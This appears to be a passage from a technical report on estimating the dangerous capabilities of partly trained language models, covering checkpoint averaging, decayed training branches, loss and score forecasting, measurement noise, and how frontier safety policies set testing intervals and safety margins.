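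Averaging over a long window can break a model. Wang, Kong and colleagues averaged 40 checkpoints from a model with 9 billion weights, covering 1.56 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. With Tian and colleagues' coefficients, the averaged model often failed to write and finish normal answers. It scored 33 to 36 points lower on GSM8K than an average of the same checkpoints with corrected coefficients, which reached about 45%. With shorter windows, Tian and colleagues' coefficients worked well, and the averaged models scored up to 42.9%.

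On knowledge and reading tests, the broken model scored close to the corrected average, and sometimes up to 1.2 points higher. A tester who checked an averaged model only on multiple-choice questions could then run it on an intrusion task, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. Wang, Kong and colleagues warn against assuming that all such averages fail this way, and a second model with 3 billion weights had much milder problems. Even so, a tester should read some of an averaged model's written answers before trusting its score.

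It is unclear how much of the gain over a raw checkpoint remains after fine-tuning. When the ByteDance team fine-tuned averaged and raw checkpoints in the same way, averaging helped only some of the time. In longer continued training, their losses converged. The 2 to 4 points that NVIDIA measured on its base model may therefore not carry over to agent tests, since models are usually fine-tuned somewhat before those tests.

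### Training a decayed branch

A decayed branch applies the real decay to a copy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy a stable-phase checkpoint, including the optimizer's saved state, and let the main run continue.
2. Choose the data: either the mixture that the main run is using or the planned final data mixture.
3. Train the copy while lowering its learning rate to the value planned for the end of the run.
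4. Give the copy the same fine-tuning and tests as the checkpoints it will be compared with.

The final learning rate matters slightly. When Hägele and colleagues lowered a cosine schedule to zero instead of to 10% of the peak learning rate, the loss improved but the average benchmark score fell from 46.26 to 45.88. A drop this small may be noise, but decaying the copy to the final learning rate planned for the full run avoids the uncertainty.

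Whether a branch is long enough depends on its number of steps as well as its share of the run. In a model with 124 million weights, Hägele and colleagues found that a schedule ending in decay outperformed a cosine schedule once the decay covered 10–20% of the steps, and that a longer decay helped little. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps, or 5%, nearly matched cosine. Tian and colleagues started branches of 100 billion tokens, or about 6,000 steps, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, so the branches ranged from 5% down to 1% of the tokens used up to that point.

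A developer can check whether a decay branch is long enough by running a second, longer branch from the same checkpoint. If the longer branch improves by no more than its extra tokens would explain, the shorter one was long enough.

When the data stayed the same, a simple average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens scored close to Tian and colleagues' decayed branch on general benchmarks at each of the five points. If a developer's own model shows the same agreement at one or two points, the developer can replace some of the later branches with averages, which saves compute over a long run.

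The gains from averaging and decay can't simply be added together. Tian and colleagues tried averaging checkpoints from within a decay and starting a decay from an averaged checkpoint, and neither beat decay alone. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) also reports that averaging interacts with the learning-rate schedule. A tester who adds 3 points for averaging to a decayed branch's score would be counting the same improvement twice.

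### Including the final data mixture

A branch can train on the final data mixture, but averaging only combines existing weights, and no checkpoint from the stable phase has seen the late data. That data can matter more than the decay itself, since a small share of instruction data more than doubled one model's GSM8K score. Tian and colleagues' main result does not show that averaging works without the late data, because they trained both of their copies on it for 400 billion tokens before comparing them.

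Even a branch may take in little of the late data if it is short. The settings of Nemotron 3 Super give a sense of scale. Its peak learning rate is $4.5\times10^{-4}$, AdamW's shrinkage strength is 0.1, and each batch holds about 25 million tokens. During the planned decay of 5 trillion tokens, the learning rate averages about 34% of its peak. By the earlier formula, updates from that phase make up

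$$1-e^{-3.04}\approx 95\%$$

of the final weights. In a branch of 100 billion tokens with the same curve, they make up only $1-e^{-0.061}\approx 6\%$. In one of 500 billion tokens, they make up about 26%.

A short branch may quickly learn the format of exam questions and remove most of the excess loss, but it will mostly lack a skill that takes trillions of tokens of code to build. A developer who has tested a branch trained on 100 billion tokens of the final data mixture should not report that the test covered the late data.

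Averaging can help with the narrower question of how different mixtures of late training data would rank against each other. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model on different kinds of late data, such as mathematics and code, and then averaged the copies in various proportions. The averages ranked possible data mixtures in nearly the same order as real training on those mixtures, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on general benchmarks, although the scores themselves were off by a consistent amount. A developer could use this method to find which of several planned mixtures would raise cyber scores most, but not how high the scores would go.

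Neither method accounts for capabilities the model may gain during the rest of the run. A copy whose decay starts at 10 trillion tokens approximates a model that finished training at slightly more than 10 trillion tokens, even if the main run will continue to 25 trillion.

### Noise in the score

A correction of 2 to 4 points is easy to lose in the noise of a small test. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent pass-or-fail problems, the standard error is

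$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

for 200 problems and a score near 50%. That is 3.5 points, so the usual 95% range is about 7 points either way. With 78 tasks, the number in AISI's cyber comparison, the standard error would be 5.7 points. NVIDIA could detect a small gain because its 12 benchmarks together contain many thousands of questions.

Comparing two models adds noise from both. If the raw and averaged checkpoints each attempt a different set of 200 problems, the difference has a standard error of 5 points. Giving both models the same problems helps, because only the problems on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the averaged checkpoint solves 16 problems that the raw one failed, and fails 10 that the raw one solved. The gain is 3 points, and its standard error is

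$$\frac{\sqrt{16+10-(16-10)^2/200}}{200}\approx 0.025.$$

At 2.5 points, the error is still nearly as large as the gain. To reduce it to 1.5 points, half the size of the gain, the tester would need about 570 shared problems at the same rate of disagreement, or about 2,200 problems per model with separate sets. Many dangerous-capability tests have far fewer, so a developer often can't tell from them whether averaging worked. The developer can instead check the averaged model on large general benchmarks before running the small test on it.

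The checkpoints themselves add another kind of noise. Two checkpoints saved shortly apart can score differently because the weights happen to be in a better or worse place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, treat each checkpoint as an ideal setting of the weights plus a random error of variance $\Sigma$. If the errors are independent, a simple average of $K$ checkpoints has an error variance of $\Sigma/K$. If they are correlated, with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between pairs, the variance is

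$$\frac{\Sigma}{K}\big[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\big].$$

Averaging ten independent checkpoints removes 90% of the variance. If the average correlation between checkpoints is 0.5, averaging ten removes only 45%, and adding more cannot remove more than half.

The *MaP* study argues that treating checkpoints as independent is a good approximation because developers save them billions of tokens apart. The simple valley model suggests that this holds only in steep directions. In a direction of steepness $\gamma$, two checkpoints $s$ steps apart have a correlation of $(1-\eta\gamma)^s$. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, as in Nemotron 3 Super, have a correlation of about 0.37 if $\eta\gamma$ is 0.001 but 0.99 if it is 0.00001. SK Telecom averaged six checkpoints only 25 steps apart at the end of pretraining, and neighbouring ones would have a correlation of about 0.98 if $\eta\gamma$ is 0.001. Averaging such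 closely spaced checkpoints may still improve a finished model, but a tester who does this halfway through a run should expect a much weaker correction.

Averaging checkpoints made scores steadier in tests by Wang, Tian and colleagues. They measured how consistently benchmark scores rose during a run, on a scale where 1 means that every later checkpoint scored higher and 0 means no trend. Averaging four checkpoints raised this measure on 13 of 14 general benchmarks, from 0.24 to 0.75 on a reading test but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on GSM8K. Part of the improvement comes from overlap between the averages. Each average shares three of its four checkpoints with the next, so the scores would change more smoothly even if the model weren't learning steadily.

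Averaging the scores of several raw checkpoints would also smooth the curve, but it wouldn't correct the understatement, because the mean of low scores is still low and lags behind if the model is improving. Averaging the weights instead can produce a model that scores higher than every checkpoint in the average. Wang, Kong and colleagues found that averages with the corrected coefficients beat the newest raw checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons and the best one in the window in 147.

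On a small test, however, steadier weights reduce the total noise only slightly. Suppose the choice of checkpoint contributes an error of 2 points and having only 200 problems contributes 3.5 points. The combined error is $\sqrt{3.5^2+2^2}\approx 4.0$ points. Averaging eight independent checkpoints cuts the checkpoint error to 0.7 points, but the combined error falls only to 3.6.

*MaP* also recommends giving the model 16 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This improved the prediction of how 12 small models would rank after fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem, half of all pairs changed order after fine-tuning, which is no better than chance. With 16 attempts, 23% did. The models differed only in their learning-rate schedule over the last tenth of training, so many of the pairs probably performed similarly before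 fine-tuning.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds suits a test of what a persistent attacker could do, but it doesn't always reduce noise. A model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so the result is close to a coin toss. The share of those 16 attempts that succeed has a standard error of only about 5 percentage points. Success rates this low are common on the hardest tasks, so a tester should record both measures.

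### Choosing what to test

Averaging takes so little compute that a developer can do it at every test, provided it has kept the checkpoints. Decaying a copy is worth the extra compute when the averaged score is near a threshold, when the planned data could change the result, or when the developer has not yet checked averaging against real decay on this model. If the methods disagree, the developer should base its protections on the higher score, unless leaked answers or chance explain it, because someone could make either model from the saved weights.

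| What is tested | What it corrects | What it misses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint | Nothing | Decay, late data, remaining tokens and post-training | Scores jump between neighbouring checkpoints, or rise sharply once decay begins |
| Averaged checkpoint | Much of the excess loss, and some of the noise between checkpoints | Late data, remaining tokens and post-training; sometimes part of a long decay | Loss on held-out text is no lower than the newest checkpoint's, or written answers are garbled or never end |
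| Decayed branch on unchanged data | Decay | Late data, remaining tokens and post-training | A longer branch from the same checkpoint scores much higher than its extra tokens would explain |
| Decayed branch on the final data mixture | Decay, and some of the effect of late data | Most of the late data if the branch is short; remaining tokens and post-training | Scores keep climbing as branches get longer, or the gain disappears when both models receive the same fine-tuning in the test's format |

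## Forecasting the final score from partial training

A developer can estimate what a model could do if its training ended now by averaging checkpoints or decaying the learning rate on a copy. When trillions of tokens remain, the developer also has to forecast what the remaining training will add. The usual method predicts the loss at the end of pretraining and then converts that loss into a score on a particular test. Loss forecasts work well when the training data stays the same. Score forecasts are much less reliable, and nearly all the public evidence about them comes from general benchmarks.

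### Predicting the final loss

The Chinchilla formula gives the loss of a completed run but has no term for the learning rate, so it can't describe a run that is still in its stable phase. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, add one. Their law for the loss at step $s$ is

$$L(s)=L_0+A\,S_1^{-\alpha}-C\,S_2,$$

$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i,\qquad S_2=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}.$$

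$S_1$ is the sum of all the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have travelled. $S_2$ grows when the learning rate falls. Tissue and colleagues included the factor $\lambda$, usually between 0.99 and 0.999, to delay the effect of each cut, because they saw the loss keep falling for a while even after they had started raising the rate again. With $\lambda=0.999$, a cut has had about 63% of its effect after 1,000 steps and 95% after 3,000. In the river-valley account, the $S_1$ term describes progress downstream and the $S_2$ term describes the weights sinking towards the river.

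To find the constants, Tissue and colleagues trained a model with 594 million weights for 20,000 steps twice, once at a constant rate and once with a cosine schedule. They fitted the law to the whole of both loss curves, which gave

$$L=2.628+0.429\,S_1^{-0.550}-0.411\,S_2.$$

They then used this equation to predict the loss of 60,000-step runs under schedules it had not been fitted to. The average error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats at a loss of 2.7.

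We can use the fitted equation to make a forecast for a WSD run. Suppose the same model trains for 60,000 steps with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, which decays linearly to zero over the last 12,000 steps.

| Point in the run | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 steps | 6.0 | 0 | 2.788 |
| 48,000 steps, as decay begins | 9.6 | 0 | 2.752 |
| 60,000 steps, after decay | 10.8 | 0.183 | 2.669 |
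| 60,000 steps, if the rate never fell | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |

The halfway checkpoint's loss is about 0.12 nats above the final model's. Learning-rate decay accounts for 0.075 of that and the remaining training for 0.044. If the developer shortens the run, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra, only the list of learning rates changes, and the forecast takes seconds to redo.

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, by Kairong Luo and colleagues, proposes a more flexible formula:

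$$L(t)=L_0+A\,(S_1+S_W)^{-\alpha}-B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\Big[1-\big(1+C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k\big)^{-\beta}\Big].$$

Here $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during warmup and $S_k$ is the sum from step $k$ onwards. The two laws differ mainly in how a cut in the learning rate takes effect. Under Tissue and colleagues' law, the benefit approaches its limit exponentially. Luo and colleagues found that after a sudden cut the loss kept falling slowly for longer than an exponential curve allowed, and that a power law fitted better. If they are right, a short decayed branch misses more of the eventual drop than Tissue and colleagues' law predicts.

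Both laws were fitted to three runs at each of three model sizes. Two of the runs lasted 24,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. The third lasted 16,000 steps and included a sudden cut to 30% of the peak learning rate. The tests included a WSD schedule, which neither law had been fitted to, and runs of 72,000 steps.

| Weights in the model | Average error of Tissue and colleagues' law (nats) | Average error of the multi-power law (nats) | Worst error of the multi-power law (% of the loss) |
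|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.58 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 0.70 |

The team that proposed the winning law made this comparison, but both sets of errors are small. For scale, repeating a run of the smallest model with different random seeds changed the loss by about 0.001. Luo and colleagues also used their law to search for a better learning-rate schedule, and in real training the resulting schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than the cosine schedule did. This is a harder test than fitting a curve, because a search tends to favor schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. Accuracy did fall at higher peak learning rates and over long runs, so the law may be less accurate for frontier runs, which are very long.

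### What the developer has to measure

While the learning rate is constant, $S_2$ is zero, so $C$ can't be estimated from the observed losses. A developer partway through the stable phase of a WSD run can estimate $L_0$, $A$ and $\alpha$ from the main run, but needs at least one decayed branch to learn how much the loss drops when the rate falls. Estimating $C$ is easier in a cosine run because the rate falls continuously, although early on it has barely changed.

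The alternative is to measure the drop in loss from decay on smaller models and scale it up. Tissue and colleagues compared constant-rate and decayed runs at several sizes and found that the drop grew with model size. They therefore multiplied $S_2$ by $N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, fitted the extended law to smaller models, and correctly predicted the loss curve of a model with 1.2 billion weights. This is some evidence that larger models gain more from decay at a given learning rate, which the earlier measurements left open. One decayed branch from the real run is still better evidence than an extrapolation from smaller models.

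$L_0$ is the limit for a run that never lowers its learning rate, not the lowest loss the model could reach. In the worked example, a very long run with decay could end below 2.628.

### Converting loss into a score

The second step usually relies on an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(L)=c+\frac{m-c}{1+e^{(L-L_{\text{mid}})/w}}.$$

The score starts at $c$, the level of random guessing, and rises towards a ceiling $m$ as the loss falls. $L_{\text{mid}}$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between $c$ and $m$, and $w$ sets how gradually the score rises. Developers fit the curve to models whose loss and score they already know.

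Forecasts of a model's final score can be accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, one with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion weights trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the larger ones. They predicted the loss on each task's correct answers, rather than general loss, and converted it into accuracy. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores on those benchmarks also tended to vary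 more between checkpoints.

An error of 2 points would be small enough for many safety decisions, but an error of 7 could easily cover the distance to a threshold, and a developer may not know in advance which to expect from a given test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. A curve that worked for one model family, validation text and prompt therefore has to be checked again when any of them changes.

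*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct text, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than those of a few specific wrong answers, so forecasting accuracy requires forecasting the wrong answers' probabilities too. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the strongest wrong answer 4% answers correctly. If more training raises these to 10% and 12%, the model answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the right answer has doubled. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, each step from raw probability to accuracy weakened the relationship with scale.

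One remedy is to forecast a measure that changes more smoothly than accuracy. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret et al., 2025) uses the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over questions. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, accuracy doesn't change but the Brier score improves. For agent tasks, a developer could measure the loss on records of successful attempts. Either measure would show progress earlier than a count of solved tasks. But safety thresholds are normally set in solved tasks, so the developer still has to convert the smoother measure into that count.

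### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

In a hypothetical set of 200 practice intrusions, guessing never succeeds, so $c=0$, and the ceiling is 100%. If $L_{\text{mid}}$ is 2.67 and $w$ is 0.02, the score rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by about 0.09 nats. The table shows how an error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score.

| Predicted loss | Predicted score (%) | Range if the loss is off by 0.005 | Range if the loss is off by 0.02 |
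|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 2 | 1–2 | 1–5 |
| 2.71 | 12 | 10–15 | 5–27 |
| 2.67 | 50 | 44–56 | 27–73 |
| 2.63 | 88 | 85–90 | 73–95 |

An error of 0.005 is typical of the loss laws, and 0.02 is close to the worst error in Luo and colleagues' test of the 400-million-weight model. On the flat part of the curve neither matters much. In the middle, the slope is

$$\left|\frac{d\,\text{score}}{dL}\right|=\frac{100}{4w}=1{,}250\ \text{points per nat},$$

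so an error of 0.02 nats turns a forecast of 50% into anything from 27% to 73%. A loss forecast that is accurate to within 1% can therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether the final model will cross a threshold.

All of this assumes that the developer knows the curve, but during the stable phase the developer may have seen only the curve's flat beginning. We can compare the curve above, A, with a curve B that has $L_{\text{mid}}=2.60$ and $w=0.0375$, using the losses from the earlier worked run.

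| Point in the run | Loss | Score on curve A (%) | Score on curve B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 2.788 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| As decay begins | 2.752 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| End of pretraining | 2.669 | 51 | 14 |

Both curves predict about one solved task out of 200 at the halfway test and about three when decay begins. A 200-task test could not distinguish them at either point, even though one curve predicts that the final model will solve half the tasks and the other predicts a seventh. Adding tasks would help a little. Results from other models whose scores have already risen from near zero would help more, provided those models resemble the new one.

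Long agent tasks are likely to have steep curves. If a task has 20 steps and the model has to get every one right, raising its per-step success rate from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but the effect is still one reason to expect an intrusion score to change faster than a score on a biology quiz.

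### Changing the data partway through

Tissue and colleagues state their law for fixed training and validation sets, but the switch to the final data mixture changes the training set. Constants fitted before the switch describe learning from the old data, so they will underestimate how fast a model improves on code if the new mixture contains more code.

The switch to late data also changes the relationship between loss and score. Late instruction data raised the exam scores of Index-1.9B, perhaps largely by making the question format familiar, so two models with the same loss on ordinary text can have quite different scores. Ostapenko and colleagues isolated this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding exam-style questions to unrelated Wikipedia articles in the training data greatly improved its scores on multiple-choice medical questions, but its scores did not visibly change when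 the same medical questions were scored by the probability of each answer's text, with no list of choices. The developer should therefore fit the curve using models that have already trained on late data like the planned mixture, or use a scoring method that depends less on format.

Training a decayed branch on the late data can measure some of that data's effect, but extrapolating from a single branch is risky. Ostapenko and colleagues trained branches of six lengths, from about 2 billion to 75 billion tokens. New data made up 10% of each branch, and they compared each one with a branch of the same length trained on the original mixture. For medical questions, web text that another model had rewritten worked better in short branches, but carefully filtered web text worked better in long ones. They suspect that the rewritten text was too repetitive for the model to keep learning from it.

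Suppose, as an invented example, that one source adds 4 points in the shortest branch and its benefit grows as the 0.1 power of the branch's length, while another adds 2 points and grows as the 0.4 power. In a branch 36 times longer, the first adds 5.7 points and the second 8.4, so a forecaster who looked only at the shortest branch would rank them in the wrong order. A forecaster needs at least two lengths to predict this reversal, and three or more to check whether a power law fits at all. Most of Ostapenko and colleagues' branches had only one random seed, so the exact curves are uncertain, but the reversal is a good reason not to multiply the gain from one short branch by a constant.

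### Sudden gains

A score can jump even when the data and the learning rate stay the same. During the first trillion tokens of its training, Index-1.9B scored around 26 on MMLU and 27 on the Chinese C-Eval, little better than guessing on four-choice questions. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33 and 36. The data mixture had not changed, and learning-rate decay was still more than a trillion tokens away.

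Li and colleagues can't explain the jump. They suggest that good data and a high, steady learning rate may let a model become strong before decay, but that doesn't explain the jump's timing. Chance is unlikely, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which keeps the sampling error below half a point, and the two tests are in different languages. The model may have picked up much of the knowledge earlier and learned around that time how to match a question to a lettered answer. If so, the probabilities it gave to the text of the correct answers would have been rising before the jump, and a tester who tracked them might have had some warning.

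At 1 trillion tokens, a forecaster would have had dozens of scores, all close to 26, and no reason to predict a rise. The released model, which also had decay and instruction data, scored 52.5 on MMLU. The jump took only 7% of the run. Results from one small model on two general benchmarks don't show how often this happens, and much larger models score well above chance on MMLU. But a frontier model may still score zero on the hardest intrusion tasks, where a long series of zeros is just as uninformative.

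### How far past trends can be trusted

A developer can also extrapolate from its previous models. The best public record for judging that approach is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published in November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's pretrained models on held-out text from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A 2026 model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

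Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the old line by nine months would have expected a fall of 0.017 and seen one of about 0.117. That error of 0.10 nats is larger than the whole effect of decay in the worked example, and on the hypothetical intrusion curve it would take a model from 8% to 92%.

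Whether the faster trend will continue depends on what caused it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it was a one-off catch-up, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster trend would predict the next model as poorly as the slower trend predicted the last one. We can't tell which explanation is right from a few closely spaced models after the break, because they would look much the same either way.

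Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the record may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected change like this would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early trend look flatter than it was. It would not explain a steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer. Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

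Forecasts within a single run are safer than this history suggests. A checkpoint's loss already reflects any improvement in the recipe, so the loss laws only have to predict the rest of that run. The history matters more for the second step, where developers use older models to convert loss into scores. OpenAI reports that abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged once losses fell below 0.8, and that nobody could have known beforehand that they would appear at those levels. It expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. It also warns that as loss nears its unknown minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability. A curve fitted to older models would then underestimate how much the newest models gain from a given drop in loss.

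Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of later training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to models like GPT-4o would have predicted the wrong score for o3 even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

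### Forecasts during reinforcement learning

Since loss can't predict these later gains, the developer needs a separate forecast for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the share of problems solved directly to the compute used:

$$R(x)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(x_{\text{mid}}/x)^{b}}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $x$ the compute spent so far, $x_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $b$ the steepness. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, stable training recipes followed such curves. With their preferred recipe, the researchers predicted the course of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its first half. The score was the share of held-out mathematics problems the model solved. These problems came from the same collection as the training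 problems, which makes the score easier to predict than performance on a new kind of task.

The forecast is much weaker near the start. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with $b=1$. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 10,000 hours, while the other has a ceiling of 80% and takes 16,000 hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
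| 2,000 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 5,000 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| 50,000 | 53.3 | 65.5 |

The runs differ by 1 point after 5,000 hours, which sampling error could easily hide, but by 12 points after 50,000 hours. A developer should therefore repeat the forecast as the run continues, and shouldn't use the first few thousand hours to argue that the ceiling is low. Forecasting during pretraining is even harder, because this curve has no points on it yet.

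### Whether anyone has checked a forecast on a dangerous capability

No public study appears to have forecast a dangerous-capability score from an unfinished training run and then compared it with the final model's score. The closest work uses results from existing models to forecast those of later ones. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted future agents' scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and on two tests of software and research engineering. They used a model's release date to predict a rating of its general ability, then used that rating to predict its score. They checked the method on past results from 38 models on general benchmarks, but the hacking forecast was for models that did not yet exist. They also did not study how a half-trained model relates to the finished one.

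OpenAI's record connects loss with cybersecurity abilities, but only in hindsight. Predicting the loss at which an ability will appear is much harder than describing which abilities appeared at a given loss, and the company acknowledges that it could not have made that prediction.

A developer could easily check its forecasts by recording a predicted range for the final score before training ends, along with the checkpoints, data plan and test settings behind it. After post-training, it would run the same test and publish both the prediction and the result. A single success would prove little, since a forecast of "still near zero" is often right for a hard test. The informative cases are those in which the score rises above its floor. Outsiders could try a small version on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, by forecasting the finished model's score on the WMDP biology questions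 from the checkpoint saved before it trained on its late data. Until someone has done this on several models and kinds of test, developers have no measured error for such forecasts, and the 2-point errors from general benchmarks are not a substitute.

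## Choosing how often to test and how much margin to leave

Nobody has measured how well developers can forecast a dangerous-capability score, so they have to repeat their tests during training and act before a score looks dangerous. The safety margin is the distance between the score that triggers action and the capability that would be dangerous. It has to cover any capability the last test missed and any the model could gain before the next result arrives. The margin needs to be wider when tests are infrequent or are run on raw checkpoints.

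### How the published intervals have changed

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic confirmed that it applied the fourfold rule to models still in training. The policy also required a margin of about sixfold in effective compute between the point where the tests gave warning and the point where a model became dangerous. Fourfold growth between tests would reduce that margin to a factor of 1.5, which would have to cover all other errors.

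In the December 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) chose a shorter interval, promising tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The online essay *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* prefers this rule to Anthropic's. It argues that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, emerged over a fivefold rise in compute, so a model's risks might change over a threefold rise or less. Testing at every doubling puts at least two tests within any fivefold rise, while testing at every fourfold rise may put only one there. This favours the shorter interval, but the rapid emergence of one ability is weak evidence of how fast skill at intrusion grows.

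In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar trigger from three months to six. It said the three-month cycle had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. Anthropic judged that the longer gap added little risk. It informally estimated that post-training improvements were equivalent to a threefold rise in effective compute each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six.

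The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. Testers instead had to informally forecast how much the results would rise before the next round as a result of further training and better elicitation. An informal forecast is more honest than a number nobody can defend, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

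Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no compute trigger for testing. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish. All of these duties begin when a model is deployed, whether publicly or internally. The policy therefore does not commit Anthropic to testing an undeployed checkpoint, such as one halfway through pretraining, although Anthropic may well do so anyway.

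The other two companies have also dropped their multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had the widest spacing, with tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities. Google DeepMind defines its margin usefully, by setting an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

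The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" during a model's life. Signatories choose these points themselves and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures, but the Code gives no figure for compute. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and the limited accuracy of past assessments. All three apply to a raw checkpoint, but the developer decides how large the margin should be.

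### How the interval and the understatement multiply

Suppose a developer tests a raw checkpoint at 5 trillion tokens and plans the next test at 20 trillion, a fourfold interval. If the missing decay is worth two to three times the tokens, as in the earlier example of a model with a billion weights, the checkpoint's score matches that of a completed run of only 1.7 to 2.5 trillion tokens. When the developer completes the run at 20 trillion, the finished model has had 8 to 12 times as much training as that shorter run, and nobody has tested anything in between.

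In general, the growth that testing can miss is

$$G = k\,u\,d,$$

where $k$ is the growth in compute from one test to the next, $u$ is the understatement expressed as a multiple of compute, and $d$ is the further growth while the developer waits for the next result. With $k=4$ and $u$ between 2 and 3, $G$ is 8 to 12 even if results arrive at once. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would not have covered that. The range for $u$ comes from loss in small models and leaves out late data and post-training, so the true factor for a frontier model on a cyber test could be smaller or a good deal larger.

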